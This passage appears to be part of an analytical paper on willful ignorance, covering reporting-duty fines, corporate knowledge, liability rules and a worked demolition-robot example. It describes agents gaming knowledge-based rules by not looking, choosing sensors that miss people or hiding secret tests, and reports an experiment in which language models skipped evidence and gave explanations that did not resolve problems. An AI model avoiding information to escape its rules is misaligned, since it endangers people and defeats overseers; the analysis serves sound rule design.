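The fine for knowingly and willfully failing to report used to be at most $150,000 for a first failure and $300,000 for later ones. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A* gives the current limits:

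| Size of service | First failure | Later failures |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 million monthly users | $850,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Smaller | $600,000 | $850,000 |

The higher fines give services a stronger reason to report what they have found, but no reason to start searching, because a service that never finds anything can't be fined. They may even give a service a reason to search less if it doesn't trust its own staff to report everything. A neighbouring section of the U.S. Code works against this by protecting services from most lawsuits and charges over the reports they make.

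Privacy is one reason to accept this weakness. When Jill looks round an abandoned house, she intrudes only on people whose lives she may be saving, but a company that searches for illegal files has to examine the messages and pictures of all its users, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The American provision that rules out a duty to search is headed "Protection of privacy".

Another way to avoid penalising knowledge is to make protection independent of it. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, whether or not they know about it. A platform can therefore check posts without losing this protection, but it also keeps the protection if it ignores what it finds.

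### Whose knowledge counts

Companies complicate all these rules because one employee may know what another doesn't. Sarch imagines a car company's chief executive who suspects that managers are faking emissions tests, turns down an internal investigation, and orders the staff never to mention the subject again. This is ordinary willful ignorance. What the company knows is less clear if the managers hide the fraud and the executive suspects nothing. Sarch argues that when employees culpably keep others in the company ignorant, courts can attribute the missing knowledge to the company. A demolition firm then couldn't protect itself by having its inspector keep quiet about finding people in a building while another employee demolishes it.

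Lawyers and accountants can profit from not knowing that their clients are committing fraud, and they may stay ignorant without consciously trying to. *Beyond Willful Ignorance* (Sarch 2017) therefore proposes that courts go beyond the existing doctrine and treat people as knowing if they repeatedly and recklessly let their ignorance continue, provided that this made them as culpable as someone who knew.

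A company's software can process a fact that no employee has seen, which raises the question of whether the company knows it. Under the Digital Services Act, a company doesn't acquire specific knowledge of illegal content merely because its software indexes the content, makes it searchable or recommends it to users based on their profiles. Companies may also use automated tools to look for illegal content. Under the Council of the EU's text, a company's own investigations can give it knowledge, but the text doesn't specify whether the company knows about a file as soon as the tool flags it or only when an employee reads the flag. If the company knows only once an employee reads the flag, it could avoid knowledge by leaving flags unread.

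The *Model Penal Code* defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association. Suppose a demolition robot assigns a 0.9 probability to someone being inside a room and demolishes it anyway. The robot isn't a person under this definition, so its estimate doesn't by itself prove that anyone was aware of the danger. A prosecutor would have to show what the people who built or ran the robot knew or suspected. If they thought it was very probably demolishing occupied rooms and switched off its logging to avoid finding out, a court could treat them as willfully blind. If it never occurred to them to read the logs, they would be negligent at most.

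## Rules under which ignorance does not pay

Courts usually apply these doctrines after someone has been harmed, but a designer can choose the demolition robot's rule before it starts work. Knowing when looking is worthwhile helps to compare the possible rules. Let p be the probability that a room is occupied, and include the 100 of harm in the calculation. As before, demolishing at once is worth 10 − 100p on average and leaving is worth 0, while looking first is worth 10(1 − p) − 1 = 9 − 10p. Looking is best when p is between 1/90 and 9/10. Below 1/90 it is better to demolish at once, and above 9/10 it is better to leave without looking.

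A good rule gets the robot to look first at the usual prior of 0.1, but lets it demolish at once at a prior of 0.005, or one room in 200, because demolishing at once is then worth 9.5 and looking first is worth 8.95.

### Requiring knowledge that the room is empty

The simplest fix is to reverse the default and use the knowledge-conditioned permission, under which the robot gets no reward unless it looks. The designer doesn't have to estimate p or assign a value to a life. The rule suits irreversible acts. Christoffersen and colleagues, for example, trained their network to delay its only guess until it had found the hint.

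The rule also makes the robot look when looking isn't worthwhile. In 1,000 rooms with a prior of 0.005, looking costs 1,000 and saves five people. Sparing those five rooms avoids 500 of harm but gives up 50 in payments, so the net loss is 550. A designer who thinks five lives are worth 1,000 looks should conclude that 100 was too low a value for a life. If a life were valued at 1,000, looking would be worthwhile whenever p was above 1/990.

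The rule does worst when the robot cannot become certain. With only its microphone, a robot following the rule never demolishes anything. A robot that counted the harm would listen once and demolish if it heard silence, which is worth 5.3 on average after subtracting 1 for listening. The robot following the rule forgoes all of that value in every room.

A designer can relax the rule by allowing demolition when the probability that a room is occupied is at most a small threshold θ, but the robot can then gain by choosing a sensor that misses people. The gain shrinks as θ does. If the prior probability of occupancy is 0.1, a robot free to design its own sensor could demolish 47 occupied rooms out of 1,000 rooms in total when θ is 0.05, but only 9 when θ is 0.01.

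### Charging the harm to the robot

The designer could instead subtract 100 from the robot's payoff whenever a demolition hurts someone. The robot still plans using its beliefs, but the penalty depends on what happens to the person in the room. This restores the payoffs from the start of this section, so the robot looks when p is between 1/90 and 9/10, without any rule about belief. It also has a reason to use good instruments, since at a prior of 0.1 a clear look is worth 2.7 more to it than the microphone.

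The planner has to consider everything it might see. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that some planners save time by assuming they will observe whatever is most likely, and that in a search such a planner never expects to find what it is looking for. If p were 0.6, a demolition robot that took this shortcut would expect to see people and have to leave, so it would leave without looking, even though looking would be worth 3 on average.

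Somebody also has to find out about the harm. If the designer detects only a fraction q of the deaths, the robot's expected charge for demolishing an occupied room is 100q. At a prior of 0.1, the robot looks only if q is above 0.2. If q is below 0.1, it will demolish a room even after seeing people inside.

Raising the charge makes up for missed deaths, but only if false alarms are rare. Suppose the only evidence is a missing-person report, which follows 5 percent of demolitions that kill someone. The charge for each report then has to exceed 400 before the robot will look. If a report also follows 3 percent of safe demolitions, the charge averages 12 for each safe demolition. That is more than the 10 the robot earns, so the robot demolishes nothing.

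One alternative is to penalize the robot before each demolition by 100 times the probability it assigns to the room being occupied. This resembles the corrective taxes that *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) compares with liability. Nobody would have to find the victims, and the robot would gain nothing by staying ignorant, because looking doesn't change that probability on average. But the designer would have to be able to read the robot's beliefs and trust them.

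Another is to pay an inspector who earns nothing from the demolition. Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, studies how to pay an expert when the truth will come out too late or not at all. For example, a firm might hire a consultant to predict a product's long-term profits but have only early sales figures to judge the prediction by. When there are two possible states, the firm does best to pay only if the report and the later evidence agree. Xia proves that even slightly informative evidence can be enough to motivate the expert, but the payment needed may grow without limit as the evidence gets weaker.

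### A duty to look

Under a duty to inquire, the robot must look whenever the expected harm that looking could prevent is greater than the burden of looking. Here, that is when 100p > 1, or p > 1/100. (Judge Learned Hand proposed a similar test for negligence in 1947, comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the loss.) This threshold is slightly lower than 1/90 because it doesn't count the 10 that the robot loses by sparing an occupied room. A designer who thinks nobody should gain from demolishing an occupied room will prefer 1/100.

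Because p is a belief, a robot can avoid the duty by not learning what would raise p. Suppose 9 of 1,000 buildings are occupied. At p = 0.009 the robot has no duty to look. But every building has a sign-in sheet by the entrance, which costs nothing to read. Fifty of the sheets have a name on them, including those in eight of the nine occupied buildings. Looking in those 50 buildings would cost 50 and prevent 800 of harm, but a robot that doesn't read the sheets never has a duty to look anywhere. The duty therefore has to apply to whole plans of inquiry, such as "read the sheet, and look if there is a name on it".

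The duty must also specify how well the robot has to look. Suppose the robot is also under the knowledge-triggered prohibition, and the duty is just to "look". If looking lowers its score by the same amount with either sensor, the robot averages 8.5 with a sensor that misses half the people and 8 with a clear one, so it will choose the worse sensor.

An agent that looks at the evidence may still respond badly to it. In Tafveez's experiment, some models inspected the evidence, found a problem and chose to fix part of it before launch. The AI monitor labeled 91 percent of GPT-5.5's explanations for this choice, and 94 percent of o3's, as acknowledging the problem without concretely resolving it. These labels were less reliable than the labels for the decision to look.

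Tafveez also removed the duty to fix problems from prompts where a model had skipped the evidence. This changed o3's decision in 64 percent of cases, Sonnet's in 8 percent and GPT-5.5's in none of 23. So a duty to act on findings can discourage at least one model from looking. The experiment didn't include a duty to look, which might counteract this effect.

### Judging the robot by what an inquiry would have shown

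The sign-in sheets suggest a more thorough repair, which is to judge the robot by what it would have believed after a proper inquiry. Let R be a reference inquiry, such as looking through the door. Let r be the result that R would have given in this room, whether or not anybody carried it out, and let e be everything the robot actually observed. The rule is

if Pr(occ | e, r) > θ, then O¬d.

The rule applies even to a robot that hasn't looked and so doesn't know r. Leaving the door shut doesn't change r, so it can't give the robot a permission that looking would have taken away.

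If R always reveals the truth, this is the world-state rule. If R means doing nothing, r carries no information and the rule is an ordinary probability threshold. For any R between these extremes, the rule excuses the robot for not knowing what the reference inquiry would have missed.

Suppose R is to listen once through the microphone, and θ is 0.05. In 1,000 rooms with a prior of 0.1, the microphone would pick up voices in 220, and the robot ought to spare those. If it demolishes all 1,000 without listening, it breaks the rule 220 times. With a penalty of F for each breach, demolishing them all earns the robot 10 − 0.22F per room, while listening and obeying earns it 6.8. It therefore listens if F is above about 14.5.

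The rule includes e because the microphone would be wrong about 135 of those 220 rooms. A robot that had seen that a room was empty shouldn't be in breach just because a microphone would have wrongly detected people. A robot that had seen people couldn't use as an excuse that the microphone would have detected no one.

The robot can still benefit from not inquiring beyond the reference inquiry. After a silent reading, a clear look has a 0.019 chance of revealing someone and making the robot lose the job, an expected loss of 0.19. That is much less than the expected loss of 1 before it listened, but it still gives the robot a reason not to look. Without looking, the robot is allowed to demolish all 780 silent rooms, 15 of which are occupied.

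The choice of R therefore matters, and a firm that profits from demolition has a motive to choose an inquiry that misses people. One alternative is to follow the custom of the trade. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey because neither had a working radio to receive weather reports. Hand held the owners responsible and reasoned that they would be responsible even if few other tugs carried radios, since a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device. The legal scholar Richard Epstein argues that Hand misread the facts and that at least 90 percent of tugs on the East Coast had radios. If he is right, custom would have led to the same verdict, but Hand's point still applies to a new trade like demolition by robot, which has no customs yet.

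Another answer, based on the arithmetic, is that R should be the inquiry with the highest net value, meaning its value after subtracting its cost, with the harm counted. At a prior of 0.1, a clear look that costs 1 has a net value of 8 and the microphone has a net value of 5.3, so R should be the clear look. If a clear look cost 5, its net value would be 4, and R should be the microphone.

Some inquiries would have failed. Suppose R is a clear look, θ is 0.2, and half of all rooms are so dusty that a robot looking in would see nothing. In a dusty room the probability stays at 0.1, so a robot that never looked may demolish it. This excuse does not weaken the robot's reason to look, though it seems too lenient toward a robot that didn't know about the dust and was lucky to have an excuse. With a charge of 100 for each breach, the robot earns 5 per room by demolishing without looking and 8.5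 by looking first, a gain of 3.5. The gain is the same with all the harm counted, since the two courses are then worth 0 and 3.5.

Proving what a look would have shown is harder, especially once the building is rubble. Whenever nobody looked, a court could presume that looking would have worked. The robot would then be willing to give up as much as 9.5 for a look worth only 4.5, because looking would also protect it from blame for deaths in dusty rooms.

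### Treating avoidance as knowledge

The last repair keeps the knowledge-triggered prohibition but treats a robot that deliberately avoided finding out as if it had known. Suppose investigators can prove avoidance with probability m, and the penalty for knowingly demolishing an occupied room is F. With a prior of 0.1, the robot looks only if mF exceeds 20. If investigators can prove avoidance one time in ten, F has to exceed 200.

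Motives are easier to establish in a planner than in a person, because a designer can rerun the planner with different payoffs. Without the prohibition, the robot would need a bonus of more than 1 to look, because looking lowers its payoff by 1. With the prohibition, it would need more than 2, because it might also lose the job. The rule therefore accounts for 1 unit of its reluctance to look. A designer can't read a language model's payoffs this way, but can compare its behaviour under different prompts. Tafveez did this and found that a warning about cancellation reduced o3's inspections.

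The repair doesn't cover agents that carelessly fail to look. Under the requirements in *Global-Tech*, it probably also wouldn't cover a robot that simply left the door shut with a prior of 0.1.

The table compares the five repairs in three situations. The assumptions are that penalties average 100 after allowing for the chance of escaping them, and that the duty to look comes with the knowledge-triggered prohibition. The reference inquiry is the most valuable one available, and the threshold is 0.05.

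| Repair | Prior 0.1, clear look | Prior 0.005, clear look | Prior 0.1, microphone only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require knowledge | Looks | Looks | Never demolishes |
| Charge the harm | Looks | Demolishes at once | Listens, demolishes if silent |
| Duty to look | Looks | Demolishes at once | Listens, demolishes whatever it hears |
| Reference inquiry | Looks | Demolishes at once | Listens, demolishes if silent |
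| Avoidance as knowledge | Looks | Demolishes at once | Demolishes without listening |

The repairs differ most clearly in the last column. With only the microphone, the knowledge-triggered prohibition never takes effect, so repairs that rely on it fail even when the robot obeys them.

### Liability and the incentive to learn

Economists have compared similar rules in accident law. Under strict liability, people who cause an accident pay for the harm however careful they were, but under negligence they pay only if they took too little care. Negligence is the usual rule in American law, while strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

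In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) asks which rules give people the right incentive to find out how dangerous their activity is. In *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) report his answers and extend them to people with insurance.

To see how the rules differ, suppose a firm doesn't know whether an accident would cause harm of 10 or 30, and the two are equally likely. If it spends x on care, the probability of an accident is 1 − 0.2√x. The total of care and expected harm is lowest if the firm spends 1 when the harm would be 10, 9 when it would be 30, and 4 when it doesn't know. The totals are 9, 21 and 16, respectively. A firm that finds out faces an average total of 15 rather than 16, so the information is worth 1 to society.

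| Rule | Firm's average cost if it learns | Firm's cost if it doesn't | Firm's gain from learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| Negligence, with a duty to become informed | 5 | 16 | 11 |
| Negligence, judged by the care that full information calls for | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Negligence, judged by the care that the firm's own information calls for | 5 | 4 | −1 |

Under strict liability, the firm's gain from learning equals the true value of the information. Under the belief-state rule in the bottom row, ignorance pays, because a firm that gets the information has to spend 1 or 9 on care, an average of 5, while one that doesn't can spend 4 and be safe from any claim. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that this happens whenever the right amount of care rises faster and faster as the harm grows.

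The rules in the middle rows have the opposite fault, because they give the firm too much incentive to become informed. An informed firm that takes proper care pays for no accidents, so 10 of the 11 it gains under a duty to become informed is harm that its victims still suffer. It would buy the information even at a price of 10, although the information saves society only 1. Kaplow and Shavell (1992), in *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, similarly conclude that demand for lawyers' advice on liability is right under strict liability and excessive under negligence.

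Courts can correct this by expecting a firm to have the information only if it would save more than it costs to get. Shavell found that a negligence rule of this kind leads to the right amount of inquiry, which supports choosing the robot's reference inquiry by its net value.

Even under strict liability, insurance can again give a firm a reason to stay ignorant of its risk. A fully insured firm that doesn't know its risk pays a certain 16 in premium and care. If it finds out, it pays either 9 or 21. The average is lower, but a cautious firm may prefer the certain 16. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this gamble classification risk and count it as a real disadvantage, so even free information can do more harm than good.

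They also describe a policy that removes it. In the example, every firm would pay a premium of 14, and a firm that learned it was dangerous and spent 9 on care would get 8 back. An informed firm would pay 15 whatever it found. The model assumes that insurers and courts can observe how much care a firm took, and they may also need to establish what the firm knew.

### Tests taken in secret

*When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) examines how to request evidence from agents who might hide what they know. Its main example is the waiting list for livers in the United States. Patients' places depend on a score calculated from laboratory tests, which hospitals must renew every seven days for the sickest patients and less often for others. Hospitals may also send new results early. In the records, changes that moved a patient up the list tended to arrive promptly, while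 those that moved a patient down tended to arrive near the deadline.

Their model has two periods and can describe a contractor who wants permission to demolish a building on Tuesday. The city wants to allow this only if the building is empty that day. There is a 0.7 chance that the building is empty on Monday, and a 0.8 chance that it stays as it was on Monday, empty or occupied, on Tuesday. The contractor can't fake an inspection but can keep the result to himself.

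A city that trusted the contractor would ask for an inspection on Tuesday unless it already had a result from Monday. The contractor can exploit this by inspecting in secret on Monday and reporting only if the building is empty. The city then gives permission without asking again, though one in five of those buildings will have people in it by Tuesday. Suppose permission is worth 1 to him, an inspection costs 0.24, and each day he has a 0.2 chance of learning the truth for free. Inspecting in secret is then worth 0.47 on average, compared with 0.45 for waiting to be asked.

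Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez prove that in such a case the city should ask for more evidence after a favourable report. It should request a Tuesday inspection if Monday's report was "empty" or if there was no report, but not if the report was "occupied". This requires more inspections than the city would otherwise want. If inspections cost the contractor nothing, the city must also ignore any result he volunteers on a day when it didn't request an inspection, or it can't expect him to be open with it.

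Secret tests are also a problem for the reference inquiry. A robot that has seen people in a room and hidden that will be judged only by what the reference inquiry would have shown. A designer can prevent this by making the robot's sensors record every observation automatically, but a transplant authority can't do the same with a hospital.

### When an agent may remain ignorant

An agent that isn't going to act usually doesn't need to know the facts that bear on the action. For example, a robot that isn't going to demolish a room doesn't have to open the door and check inside, unless it has a separate duty to keep watch, as the hospital does.

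An agent may also act without looking if the burden of every available inquiry outweighs the harm it would prevent. Both should include effects on other people. The robot may therefore demolish without looking at a prior of 0.005, as long as it hasn't kept that figure low by ignoring the sign-in sheets. But suppose that looking into someone's home is an intrusion that counts for 3.5. Looking is then better than demolishing at once only if p is above 0.05, compared with 1/90 when the intrusion isn't counted.

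If the intrusion counts for 8 or more, looking is never the best course, but when p is above 0.1, the robot should still leave the room alone rather than demolish it without looking. Respect for privacy can justify not knowing who is in a building, but the risk to anyone inside remains. A less intrusive inquiry, such as knocking, may avoid the conflict.

Some procedures depend on ignorance. In many drug trials, the doctors who assess the patients don't know who received the drug, because knowing might bias their judgement. Orchestras hold auditions behind a screen for the same reason. Good's theorem doesn't rule out the value of such procedures, because it applies to agents that use information perfectly, and people don't. A duty to inquire would defeat the purpose of both procedures.

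Unlike a closed door, the screen hides a fact that shouldn't affect the decision. Drug trials are less simple, because the hidden information could show that the drug is killing people. Many trials therefore have an independent committee that can see which patients received the drug and recommend stopping the trial. The doctors are allowed to remain ignorant because the committee has the information and a duty to act on it. A company that tells its engineers not to read accident reports can't claim the same excuse if nobody else reads them.

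On this account, an agent's motive doesn't determine whether the agent may remain ignorant. At a prior of 0.005, a contractor who doesn't look because he would hate to lose the job violates no obligation, though his reason is a poor one. At 0.1, a contractor should look or leave the building alone, even if his motive for not looking is that he hates to disturb people.
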